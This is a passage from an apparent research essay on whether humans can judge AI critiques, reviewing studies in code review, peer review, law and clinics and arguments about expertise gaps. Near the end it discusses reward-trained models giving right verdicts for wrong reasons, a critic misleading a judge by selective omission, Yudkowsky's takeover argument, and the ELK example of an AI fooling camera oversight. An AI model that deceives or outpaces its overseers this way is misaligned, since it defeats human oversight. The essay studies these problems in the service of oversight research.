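This figure could understate or overstate how many comments were true. Programmers may leave a true comment alone because the bug doesn't matter. They may also make a change without deciding whether the comment was right, particularly when Codex can write the fix for them. Over 80% of the reactions programmers left on comments were positive, but reactions measure preference. Trębacz and colleagues also say that fewer accepted changes now need bug fixes later. That would be a much closer measure of whether verdicts were correct, but they give no figures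 for it.

These judges are about as well qualified as anyone could be, since they are checking claims about code that they wrote or commissioned and can run. The system's designers also made the judges' job easier by reducing false alarms. They gave the reviewer access to the whole codebase and let it run programs, and they chose to let it miss some bugs rather than comment on doubtful ones, which makes sense for a product that people are free to ignore. Programmers therefore see relatively few false critiques, so we can learn little from their behaviour about how well they would reject them.

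### Reviewers of scientific papers

Academic conferences have run the largest trials. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised experiment covering nearly 45,000 reviews for ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. The AI system checked the reviews rather than the papers, looking for comments that were vague, rude or based on a misunderstanding. It then sent reviewers private suggestions, which they could ignore.

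Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Thakkar and colleagues estimate that reviewers adopted 12,222 of almost 70,000 suggestions. Two AI researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases, though Thakkar and colleagues had picked cases where the reviewer adopted most of the suggestions. Papers in the feedback group had a slightly higher acceptance rate, 32.3% against 30.8%, but the difference could easily be chance.

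Most of the suggestions asked reviewers to be more specific, which a reviewer can do without settling any question of fact. In one exception, a reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system replied that one of the paper's tables seemed to give results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3. Looking at one table is enough to settle a critique like this. But Thakkar and colleagues had required the system to be certain and to quote the paper whenever it alleged a misunderstanding, and it rarely alleged one. These requirements kept out false critiques and probably many true ones.

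A year later, AAAI-26, another large AI conference, gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one AI review alongside at least two human ones (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The AI reviews were clearly labelled as AI-generated and gave no score. Authors and committee members could then fill in a survey on the reviews they had seen.

On a five-point scale, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors and 0.61 points higher for raising points they hadn't considered. They also thought the AI reviews overemphasized minor issues more and contained more technical errors of their own. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review contained something a human reviewer would have had trouble catching, but only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper,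 while 55.6% said it had not.

These opinions come from people who chose to respond and knew which review came from a machine. Nobody checked whether the technical errors they credited the AI with finding were real. The 13.8% figure may be low because the human reviews already covered the main problems, because committee members thought the AI's points were correct but unimportant, or because they didn't have time to check them. Reviewers usually know the field, but some of these points would have taken days to verify.

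Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 flaws in published papers. Their system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single request to the same kind of model. The system did best on flaws in correctness (76%) and worst on flaws in how a paper presented its significance (45%). Another AI model decided whether each review had identified the flaw, so the experiment tested whether a critic can locate flaws, without requiring a human judge to confirm them.

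### Law students checking court files

Better evidence about verdicts comes from a controlled experiment on debt cases in Los Angeles. When the defendant doesn't respond to the lawsuit, the company that owns the debt can ask for a default judgment. Court staff must then check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements, and they have about four minutes per case. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students do this work, with 80 minutes of training and up to ten minutes per case. A randomly chosen group also had an AI assistant, which recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each requirement and gave a short explanation with the relevant quotes or tables from the file. The researchers counted the majority answer of three trained annotators as correct.

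Averaged across requirements, assisted students answered correctly 5.3 percentage points more often and took 26% less time. They gained most where the relevant fact could be anywhere in a long file. For example, accuracy rose from 78% to 88% when students judged whether the file supported the date of the last payment and the company had sued in time. Checking for proof of who had owned the debt at each stage takes more reasoning, and the rise there from 88% to 93% was not statistically significant.

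The students also became better at telling good cases from bad ones, not just more suspicious. With assistance, they correctly rejected 82% of the cases that had a defect serious enough to rule out a judgment, up from 73%, and correctly accepted 91% of the cases that didn't, up from 82%. Only 11 reviews involved such a defect, so the first improvement amounts to a single case, but the second is based on many more reviews. On several requirements, the main benefit was that students alleged fewer defects that weren't there.

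However, the assistant alone was right 87% of the time on the last-payment requirement, against 88% for the students using it, so a student who copied every recommendation would have scored about the same. The students evidently didn't simply copy, because they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. But they accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students had got right.

The quotes make the assistant's claims easier to check. If the assistant says that the last payment was on December 4, 2022, the student can read the quoted sentence and do the subtraction. This takes far less time than searching 55 pages and requires no legal knowledge beyond what the training supplied.

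### Health workers in Kenya and Nigeria

Clinics are a harder test because the people receiving the critiques often know less medicine than the critiques require. In Kenya, clinical officers with three years of academic training and a one-year internship treat most primary-care patients. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, gave some of them a tool called AI Consult, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the notes as the officer writes them. If the model detects a serious problem, a red alert appears and the officer has to acknowledge it before going on.

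Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits the AI tool with helping her recognise a possible heart defect that she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist later confirmed it. She could hear the evidence for the tool's critique herself, and the specialist could settle whether it was right.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), the first study of the tool, covered 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who read the records judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The share of visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35% as clinicians learned what the tool flagged. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to feel better.

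*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test of patients' health, a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Experts again rated the notes of officers with the tool more highly. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the data were compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. Failures were so rare that the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

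Agweyu and colleagues also asked an expert panel to assess 1,000 of the red alerts and how officers responded to them. The panel rated 918 alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 716 cases. At most 82 of those decisions involved the less reliable alerts, so at least 634 involved good ones. Most of the mistakes were therefore probably failures to act fully on true critiques. The figures don't show why officers failed to do so. An officer might not have believed the alert, or might have believed it but lacked time or access to the test or drug.

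*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) found a different problem at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The 21 health workers had a three-year diploma focused on community and preventive care, and many of the patients were outside their usual practice. Each worker examined a patient, wrote a care plan, and revised it after receiving feedback from a language model. A physician independently examined and treated the same patient, then compared the worker's original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

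The workers liked the feedback and often acted on it, changing their prescriptions for 54% of patients. But the physicians saw little or no improvement. The model made nearly four recommendations per patient, and those about tests and drugs were about as likely to move the plan away from the physician's decisions as towards them. Workers followed about a third of the recommendations. Although the researchers had trained them to treat the feedback as possibly wrong and to adopt only what they agreed with, they were only slightly better than chance at picking the recommendations that brought their plan closer to the physician's.

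Agreement with a physician is an imperfect measure of whether the workers were right, because the physicians had themselves examined the patient and, by the time they compared the plans, had seen test results that the workers lacked. But the results based on laboratory tests were no more encouraging. After feedback, workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more such tests for urinary infections and anaemia. They didn't detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

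Academic physicians who read only the written notes did prefer the revised plans. The Kenyan ratings of diagnoses and treatment plans also came from people reading notes, which is a reason for caution about those results. A language model is good at making notes more complete and consistent, and a reader who never met the patient may mistake that for better care.

### Judges who couldn't have found the flaw themselves

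The summary labelers and the law students could have found most of these flaws themselves with enough time, and OpenAI's programmers often could have too, so the critic mainly saved them time searching. This supports using critics where reviewers are short of time. It is weaker evidence about judges who lack the knowledge to follow a critique, because an extra hour may not help them. McAleese and colleagues noticed that their contractors sometimes didn't know the Python libraries involved, but they didn't report how often those contractors kept true and false comments about unfamiliar libraries, which would have been useful to know.

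Higher accuracy alone doesn't show that a judge is checking a critic's claims. Suppose 92% of the claims are true, which is roughly the share of Kenyan red alerts that the experts endorsed. A judge who understands none of the claims and accepts them all will be right 92% of the time. Only the cases where the critic is wrong can show whether the judge is checking or deferring.

*EduPanel* (2026) did this with a system of AI agents that assesses teaching videos, planting errors in the system's output and asking education experts how far they agreed with it. The experts rejected 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. So they could partly tell wrong outputs from correct ones, but they failed to reject more than half of the errors, even in their own field. They revised their own ratings about as often after seeing a wrong output (21%) as after a correct one (17%).

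People's sense of how well they are checking isn't reliable. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), researchers built a display that showed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made in carrying it out. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident in their decisions, but those decisions weren't meaningfully more accurate.

A direct test of a large expertise gap would need judges who lack the relevant knowledge, a mixture of true and false critiques that sound equally expert, and someone else who knows which critiques are true. Planting flaws meets the last requirement, because whoever plants a flaw knows what it is, but people can only plant flaws they understand. The Nigerian study comes closest to meeting the other two, because its judges were health workers with limited training and the critic's advice was often unhelpful. Its result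 was the least favourable of any study here. The health workers changed their plans a great deal and chose among the recommendations almost at random.

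## Critiques that need knowledge the judge does not have

The health workers in Kano could read every recommendation the model made, and most of them could probably see what changes it called for. But they seem to have lacked the medical knowledge to tell a good recommendation from a bad one. This is the main counterexample to the assumption that a flaw is easy to confirm once someone points it out. The critic has found a real flaw and stated it clearly, but the judge still can't confirm it. The first three of the argument's six premises hold, and the fourth or fifth fails.

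The *expertise gap* is the knowledge that a judge needs to follow a critique but doesn't have. It depends on the critique as well as the judge. A programmer may easily follow a comment about a loop but not one about encryption.

### What it takes to recognise a right answer

Psychologists who study groups ran into this problem long before AI researchers did. They wanted to know when one person with the right answer can win over the others. Laughlin and Ellis (1986), in *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks*, called a solution *demonstrable* if four conditions hold:

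1. The group agrees on a conceptual system, such as arithmetic.
2. The group has enough information to solve the problem within that system.
3. The members who are wrong know enough to recognise the right answer when someone shows it to them.
4. The member who is right has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it to them.

A better critic helps mostly with the fourth condition. The third is about the judge, and a clear explanation can reduce how much the judge needs to know, but rarely to nothing. The people who are wrong also need some motivation of their own. *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (Niccum, 2022) describes work on teams by the business researcher Nate Meikle, who remarks that people may care more about pleasing the boss than about being right.

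When all four conditions hold, one correct person can be very persuasive. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, used this puzzle: Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Most people answer that we can't tell, because we don't know whether Linda is married. The right answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her.

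In one experiment, 166 people gave the usual wrong answer to a puzzle and then read a short argument for the right one. Of these, 65 (39%) changed their minds, and 62 of the 65 could then explain why. Another 19 people who had solved the puzzle read an argument for the wrong answer, and none of them switched.

A control experiment comes closer to testing premise 5, that a judge accepts true critiques and rejects false ones. The researchers changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another *married* person, which makes "we can't tell" the correct answer, and showed people the same arguments as before. The argument for "yes" sounded just as good but was no longer valid, and it persuaded only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly. So people were responding to the argument's logic, not just to how it sounded.

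Discussion worked better than a single written argument. Trouche and colleagues had students solve the puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. In 11 of the groups they analysed, at least one member had already found the right answer, and all 11 groups adopted it. In five of these, one person persuaded companions who all had the same wrong answer. The person with the right answer wasn't always the most confident. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier report in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* that in larger groups, a counterintuitive answer spread when people could argue about it, but hardly or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

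These results are encouraging for critics, but the puzzles required no special knowledge. Even on these puzzles, 61% of the people who read one sound argument against their answer kept that answer. A judge who reads a single critique and can't ask questions may do no better.

The exceptions that Trouche and colleagues discuss are more relevant to an expertise gap. In an experiment by Levin and Druyan (1993), 13-year-olds had to solve a problem that depended on the difference between ordinary speed and angular speed. Two points on a spinning wheel have the same angular speed because they complete a turn in the same time, but the outer point has a higher ordinary speed because it covers more distance. The children presumably didn't know this distinction, and they gave more wrong answers after discussing the problem than before. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the children who were wrong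 may have had quite sensible arguments. If so, listening to arguments can make a judge who lacks the relevant concept more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

### Statements a novice cannot assess

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He divides experts' statements into two kinds. *Esoteric* statements belong to the field of expertise, and the layperson can't tell from personal knowledge whether they are true. *Exoteric* statements lie outside the field, and the layperson may be able to check them, either immediately or later.

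In a footnote, Goldman distinguishes two ways a statement can be esoteric to a novice. It is semantically esoteric if the novice doesn't understand it, usually because of technical vocabulary. It is epistemically esoteric if the novice understands it but still can't assess whether it is true. A critic can fix the first problem by writing more clearly, but not the second. Clear writing may even hide the second problem, because a judge who understands every word may feel able to decide.

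Suppose that a judge without medical training has to assess a treatment plan, and a critic objects: "The plan prescribes clarithromycin to a patient on simvastatin. Clarithromycin blocks CYP3A4, so simvastatin will build up and may destroy muscle tissue. The plan is unsafe." This critique is short, specific and true. Its premises differ in how far the judge can check them:

1. The plan prescribes clarithromycin (an antibiotic), and the patient takes simvastatin (for cholesterol). This is exoteric, since the judge can read both names in the notes.
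2. Clarithromycin blocks CYP3A4. This is semantically esoteric until the critic explains that CYP3A4 is an enzyme that breaks down many drugs, including simvastatin. After that it is epistemically esoteric.
3. The build-up can be large enough to destroy muscle. The judge knows what this means but has no idea whether it is true.
4. Therefore the plan is unsafe. Even if the judge accepts the other premises, this may not follow, because the patient might be able to stop taking simvastatin until the antibiotic course is over.

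Goldman says that novices are badly placed to assess this last kind of step too, because they usually don't know the facts that could defeat or rescue an expert's argument.

If the notes and the critique named azithromycin, a related antibiotic that hardly affects the enzyme, instead of clarithromycin, the critique would be false. But our judge could still confirm only that both names are in the notes. A judge who relies on these checks alone has to accept both critiques or reject both. This judge therefore cannot check the flaw, however precisely the critic locates it.

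Checking the part of a critique that needs no special knowledge can mislead a judge. A judge who finds the quoted line in the plan has learned that the critic read the plan, but may take this as a sign that the rest of the critique is right. CriticGPT's comments on the encryption program could mislead a judge in the same way, since anyone can find the lines they refer to.

The boundary between the two kinds of statement also depends on the judge's tools. With a drug reference, this judge could look up both interactions in a minute and get both verdicts right. That is much better than taking the critic's word, because the critic didn't write the reference. But the judge is relying on pharmacologists instead of checking the pharmacology, and the reference covers only interactions that somebody has already studied. A critic better than all human experts would sometimes report flaws that no reference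 contains.

Sometimes a claim that needs expert knowledge has a consequence the judge can check without it, as when a judge confirms a security hole by running the attack. The drug critique also has a testable consequence, but to test it the judge would have to give the patient both drugs and wait for the muscle damage that the critique is meant to prevent.

Goldman also considers signs of which expert is more trustworthy, such as how well each answers the other's objections. Those signs give a judge reason to believe a critic, but they don't enable the judge to check the critique.

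### Why experts cannot always prove what they know

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano doubt that experts can always break an esoteric premise down into steps that a layperson can verify. They developed this view while running debates in which both debaters had thought about a physics problem. Barnes told the podcaster Daniel Filan that the judges were online workers who knew little physics.

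They compare two sets of questions. In the first, an expert is justified in being 90% confident of an answer. In the second, the expert could also write, in a reasonable time, an argument that justifies 90% confidence and that a layperson can understand and verify at every step. They have not measured the two sets, but the first seems much larger to them, and they give two reasons.

One reason a critique can need knowledge the judge lacks is that experts use concepts that shorten their arguments. A physicist can reject a design for a perpetual motion machine in one sentence by pointing out that it would produce more energy than it takes in. Someone who doesn't accept the conservation of energy would need an account of the forces on every wheel and weight, and a new account for each new machine.

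The other reason is that experts often trust their concepts because of experience, not because they derived them from simpler principles. A doctor who has seen thousands of sick children may be right that a child is getting worse without being able to say exactly why. Barnes told Filan that a model may similarly rely on a rule of thumb because it worked on all the training data. To check that the rule worked, the judge would have to go through the data, which isn't practical for every question.

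When Barnes and Christiano tried to write out honest arguments for their physics questions, some reached around 30 statements with less than half of the argument written. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on a single statement, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

Suppose an argument has 60 steps, all of them necessary, and the judge is 99% sure of each one. If the errors are independent, the judge should be 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%, confident that the whole argument is right. To be 90% confident, the judge would have to be about 99.8% sure of each step. The physicist doesn't need to be this sure of each step, because he or she knows the answer without going through the 60 steps.

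The debate rules had the opponent pick out the weak step so that judges would not have to read such arguments in full. But a dishonest debater can build an argument whose error nobody can find.

Barnes and Christiano were writing about answers, and their point is probably weaker for critiques, since a critic only has to show that one step fails. But the critic's reason may also come from experience, or depend on a concept that took years to learn. Convincing a layperson of the flaw could then take as long an argument as convincing them of the answer.

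### An air conditioner in the thirteenth century

*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), which argues that superhuman AI would very likely kill everyone, gives an example with a much wider gap in knowledge. If people in the thirteenth century were shown the correct design for an air conditioner, they could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on laws of physics they didn't know.

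Yudkowsky uses the example to argue that a superintelligence could defeat people with a strategy they wouldn't understand even if they saw it. In the same list, he denies that an AI system could produce anything that is both powerful enough to save the world and possible for people to check before using it. He doesn't discuss critics there, but we can add one to the example. Suppose the design lacks the narrow valve where the fluid loses pressure and turns cold. A critic points to the place in the drawing and says that the machine won't work without a valve there. The medieval readers can find the place, but they have no way to tell this correct criticism from a false claim that the machine needs a second fan.

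If they could build the machine, though, they could reject the design without understanding the objection, because they could switch it on and see that the room stays warm. So the example is less worrying than it looks for flaws that soon show up in use.

The problem is more worrying for flaws that don't show up when the machine is used. Many twentieth-century cooling systems used chlorofluorocarbons, gases that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. A machine with this flaw cools the room perfectly. Scientists needed chemistry and measurements of the atmosphere to confirm the flaw, and testing the machine at home would not have helped. A critic that warned our medieval readers about it would have been right, but they would have had no good reason to believe the warning.

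A modern argument about air conditioners shows that knowing the physics may not be enough either. The essay *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds…* criticizes portable units with a single hose. These units blow air out of the house, and warm outside air gets in to replace it. Anyone can follow this criticism, but one commenter, after reading about designs and ratings for about an hour and a half, thought that both the essay and a reply to it got some things wrong. Part of the disagreement was over how much efficiency the units lose and whether the official ratings already account for the loss. The commenters could confirm that the flaw existed without settling how much it matters (premise 6).

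### Two gaps in famous proofs

Mathematics should suit critics, because a proof is either valid or not and a critic can name the exact step that fails. Two famous cases show how much this helps an outsider.

In June 1993, Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Simon Singh's book *Fermat's Last Theorem* (1997) describes how Nick Katz, one of the referees, emailed Wiles questions as he checked part of the manuscript. Wiles answered most of them easily, but one turned out to concern a real gap, because his method didn't give the bound he needed on the size of an object called a Selmer group. In December, Wiles told other mathematicians that this calculation was not yet complete. He repaired the proof with his former student Richard Taylor, and it appeared in 1995. The published proof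 was about 129 pages long and took months to verify, according to *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (Bailey, 2026).

The second case began in 2012, when Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four long papers containing a claimed proof of the abc conjecture. The conjecture is that if a + b = c, where a, b and c are positive whole numbers with no common factor, then c is rarely much larger than the product of the different primes that divide them. For 5 + 27 = 32, those primes are 2, 3 and 5, and c is slightly larger than their product, 30. Mochizuki's argument used a large theory of his own, which few other mathematicians could follow.

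In March 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki. They then wrote *Why abc is still a conjecture* (2018), which locates the problem in the proof of Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. Very roughly, the proof compares sizes measured in several separate copies of the real numbers, as one might compare prices in several currencies. Scholze and Stix argue that if you convert between the copies consistently, the resulting inequality is too weak to prove anything.

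Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory and simplified it by treating copies as the same when the argument depends on keeping them apart. His institute's journal, of which he was chief editor, published the papers in 2021, though he took no part in handling them. By the end of 2025 neither side had conceded, and most number theorists outside Mochizuki's circle did not accept the proof.

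This is about as well located as a flaw in a difficult proof can be. An outsider can open the third paper, find Corollary 3.12, and confirm that the rest of the argument depends on it. But the disputed claim is that the copies may be treated as the same, which is semantically esoteric to most people and epistemically esoteric to many mathematicians. Laughlin and Ellis's first condition may fail as well as their third. If Mochizuki is right, the two sides don't agree on what the objects in the proof are.

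An outsider in 1993 could not check Katz's objection to Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, because hardly anyone without training in number theory knew what a Selmer group was. But anyone could learn that Wiles had accepted the objection, and this settled the matter for people who could not follow it.

Wiles's concession was very good evidence that the objection was right, because he understood the proof better than anyone and had the most to lose if it failed. But those who relied on his concession were still taking an expert's word rather than checking the flaw themselves, and they learned nothing that would help them judge an objection to another proof.

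The strength of such evidence depends on how readily the author concedes. Suppose a judge thinks a critique has a 50% chance of being true, and that this kind of author concedes 70% of true critiques and 2% of false ones. A concession raises the probability that the critique is true to 97%, and a refusal lowers it to 23%. If the author is stubborn and concedes only 10% of true critiques and 2% of false ones, a concession still raises the probability to 83%, but a refusal lowers it only to 48%. An outsider can therefore learn little from Mochizuki's refusal without knowing how he behaves when he is wrong.

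AI systems could fail in the opposite direction by conceding too easily. If a model gives way whenever anyone objects, it will accept false critiques as often as true ones, so its concessions are no evidence that a critique is correct. A judge would have to test how the model responds to objections known to be false before giving its concessions any weight.

Computers can now check some of what outsiders can't. In September 2026, the mathematician who writes the blog Xena reported in *FLT* (2026) that an internal Anthropic model had written a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The proof follows a 1995 account of the repaired argument, so it confirms the theorem and Wiles and Taylor's general approach. It doesn't confirm Katz's objection to the earlier version, because the repaired proof could work whether or not the original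 step failed.

In 2025, Mochizuki also supported translating his theory into Lean. A complete translation would be far better evidence than either side's word. An incomplete one would be harder to interpret, because the translators might be stuck at a real gap or might not have finished yet.

A successful translation would also leave the outsider with something to judge. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) says that Lean code is an important signal, but that people need to run some tests before relying on code written by an AI system. In many cases nobody had systematically run them, including for the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI had released the month before, about 45% of which came with Lean code. Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. This is fairly easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, which fits on one line, but it would take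 expertise to read the definitions behind a corollary stated in Mochizuki's own concepts.

### Can the critic teach the judge?

One reply is that the critic should teach the judge whatever the judge needs to know. Goldman sets this possibility aside because he assumes that novices will lack the time, money or ability to become experts before they have to decide. That assumption is reasonable for a juror listening to two engineers, but it may be too strict for a judge working with an AI critic, which can explain things at any hour, at any length and at little cost.

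Trouche and colleagues tested whether people who had reached the right answer in a group understood it. After the discussion, each student attempted two new puzzles alone. One had the same logic as the puzzle about Paul, Linda and Patrick. The other had a different logic that made "we can't tell" the correct answer, so a student who had only learned to say "yes" would get it wrong. Of the 55 students whose groups had found the right answer, 31 solved both.

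The 55 included 19 who had solved the original puzzle without help, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. If all 19 also solved the new ones, only 12 of the other 36 did, and the remaining 24 had accepted a correct argument they could not use on a new case. An explanation from the experimenter worked rather better for 10-year-olds with arithmetic problems. Between 55% and 57% of the children then solved new versions of the problems, whereas between 7% and 25% of all the children had solved the originals.

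The altered puzzle suggests a way to test whether teaching has worked. The judge should assess new critiques without the critic's help, including some false ones that a person who only half understood the lesson would not catch. If he can reject those, he has learned to check such critiques himself rather than only to repeat the explanation.

Whether teaching can achieve this depends largely on whether the judge can test the lessons. Symlinks are easy to test. Once the critic has explained them, the judge can create one inside /safedir, open it and see a file from outside. The judge then doesn't need to trust the critic about symlinks, and can even test the critic's suggested repair on the same link. It would find that the link still gets through.

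The drug critique is a hard case. The critic can explain what enzymes do, how CYP3A4 breaks down simvastatin and what happens when another drug blocks it. But even if the explanation is excellent, each sentence adds a claim that the judge can't test. The judge now has to trust the critic about the biochemistry as well as the drug interaction, yet will probably feel more confident.

A few true lessons can produce a wrong verdict. Suppose the critic teaches the judge that clarithromycin belongs to a family of antibiotics called macrolides, and that several macrolides block the enzyme. Both statements are true. Azithromycin is also a macrolide, so if the critic doesn't mention that it is an exception, the false critique about it will seem to follow from what the judge has learned. The omission needn't be deliberate, since teachers often leave out exceptions, but a critic that wanted to mislead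 the judge could do it without teaching anything false.

Independent sources partly solve this problem. A judge who studies from a textbook and checks their answers to its exercises has learned from people with no stake in the critique. Someone who wanted to understand the gap in Wiles's proof could have learned much of the background this way, because it was already in the literature. Mochizuki's theory was harder to learn independently, because he had invented it and the people best able to teach it were mostly close to him.

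If someone spent years learning the theory and came out convinced, the rest of us would still find it hard to tell whether they had verified Corollary 3.12 or just got used to it. People who find a theory unconvincing also tend to stop studying it, so agreement among those who finish is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

The judge also needs enough time to be taught. Suppose it takes 20 hours to learn enough pharmacology to check one family of drug interactions, and 10 minutes to check each critique after that. Almost nobody would spend 20 hours learning to check a single critique. Over 200 critiques, the average is 16 minutes each, including the learning time, which many clinics could spare. So teaching makes most sense when the same kind of flaw keeps coming up. For a rare flaw, it will usually be quicker to find a judge who already knows the subject, if one exists.

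## Flaws that cannot be put as a short claim

Most people can tell a photo of a cat from a photo of a dog at a glance, but would find it hard to explain why a particular cat isn't a dog. A critic can similarly recognize that an answer is bad without being able to explain why. Choosing a judge who knows the subject doesn't help then, because the critic has given the judge nothing to check. The third premise fails here, because it requires the critic to state the flaw as a claim the judge can consider without evaluating the whole answer.

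### Detecting a flaw without naming it

Saunders and colleagues, who use the cat example, measured models separately as *discriminators*, which give only the probability that an answer has a flaw, and as critics, which have to name one. If a model is better at discriminating than at critiquing, it may be detecting flaws that it doesn't name.

To put the two abilities on one scale, the researchers used each of them to choose between two answers to the same question. They compared three numbers:

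- G (generator) is the average quality of a single answer from the model.
- D (discriminator) is the average quality of the answer that the discriminator prefers out of two.
- C (critique) is the average quality of the answer that comes off better when the model writes one critique of each and somebody rates how serious each critique is. An invalid critique counts as the least serious.

Suppose a model answers correctly 60% of the time, so G is 60%. Both answers are right in 36% of pairs, and exactly one is right in 48%. The choice between answers affects accuracy only in this second group. If the discriminator picks the right answer in 90% of those pairs, D is 36% + 0.9 × 48%, or about 79%. If choosing by the critiques gives the right answer in 75% of them, C is 72%, so the gap between D and C is about seven points. Because both answers are to the same question, the discriminator can't do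 well just by recognising which questions are hard.

The gap was positive for summaries and 3-SAT, meaning that the discriminator did better, and negative for six-digit addition and RACE, a reading-comprehension task. For summaries, it was about the same size in small and large models. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) concluded that the models could detect some problems they couldn't or didn't put into words, and called reducing the gap an important priority.

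The negative gaps don't mean that a model could explain more than it could detect, because critiques get help that the discriminator doesn't. A person (for summaries) or a program (for the artificial tasks) checks each critique before it counts towards C. For example, the model can guess that a digit is wrong, and the program throws out the guess if the digit is right. This is a real advantage of critics, since an unsure critic can still be useful if the judge is reliable.

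When people saw eight critiques of each summary instead of one, C rose closer to D but still appeared to fall short of it.

Part of the positive gap for summaries may have causes other than unreported flaws, however. Saunders and colleagues point out that a discriminator might recognise a labeler's writing style and have learned that this labeler's summaries tend to have more flaws. That would help it choose the better summary without detecting any flaw in the worse one. The writing style may be good evidence of quality, but it doesn't identify a flaw, so the model couldn't turn it into a critique even if it were better at expressing what it knew. The discriminator had also learned from the same kind of human ratings that later served as the measure of quality. If labelers consistently missed some flaws, it could score well by missing them too.

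A good discriminator can't simply replace the critic. If nobody knows about some common type of security hole, people will label code that contains it as safe, and a discriminator trained on those labels will do the same. A critic might still point out the hole, because people could confirm it once they knew where to look.

### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

Those models are from 2022. More recent experiments measure how often a model that correctly rejects an answer can also give the right reason, which is a slightly different question.

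In *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 11 models judged 888 AI-written proofs and explained their verdicts. Another model compared each explanation with an expert's analysis. GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but only 55% with a sound explanation. So about a quarter of its correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete reason. Requiring a sound explanation lowered the rejection rate by an average of 12 percentage points across the 11 models. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell by only three points, but it had rejected just 38% of the invalid proofs.

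Some of the 12 points are probably due to luck. A model that reports a nonexistent flaw in a proof with a different, real flaw reaches the right verdict without having detected anything, so the 12 points can't all come from flaws that models detected but failed to state.

Training can also encourage correct verdicts given for bad reasons. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first rewarded a model for giving each proof a score close to an expert's. The model could earn the full reward on a flawed proof while listing flaws that weren't there. The researchers then multiplied the reward by a second model's rating of the explanation, so that a correct score with a worthless explanation earned nothing. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed just as accurate. Because those ratings came from the second model, the first may partly have learned to write explanations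 that the second rates highly, whether or not they are better. Still, the result suggests that some of the gap between correct verdicts and good reasons comes from what developers reward, which they can fix.

Models have less trouble when the evidence is in a document. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) altered passages in a set of documents and had models check answers based on them. When a model reported an error, it cited an altered passage at least 94% of the time.

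A model can point to the right place without reliably detecting whether anything is wrong there. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models on pairs of clinical notes, one with an error and one without. In one set of notes, the evidence that the models cited in the faulty note overlapped with the error 69% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing. Yet the models often flagged both notes as wrong, and in 38% of those pairs they cited the relevant sentence in both. A judge who trusted a critique because it cited a precise location would have upheld a false critique of the correct note.

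### A diamond that looks safe

Saunders and colleagues accept that their approach doesn't address problems a model can't put into words, and suggest that these may be a core difficulty in making AI systems safe. The best-known account of that difficulty is a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the camera would show after each one, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these sequences may be far too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake while the video still looked perfect.

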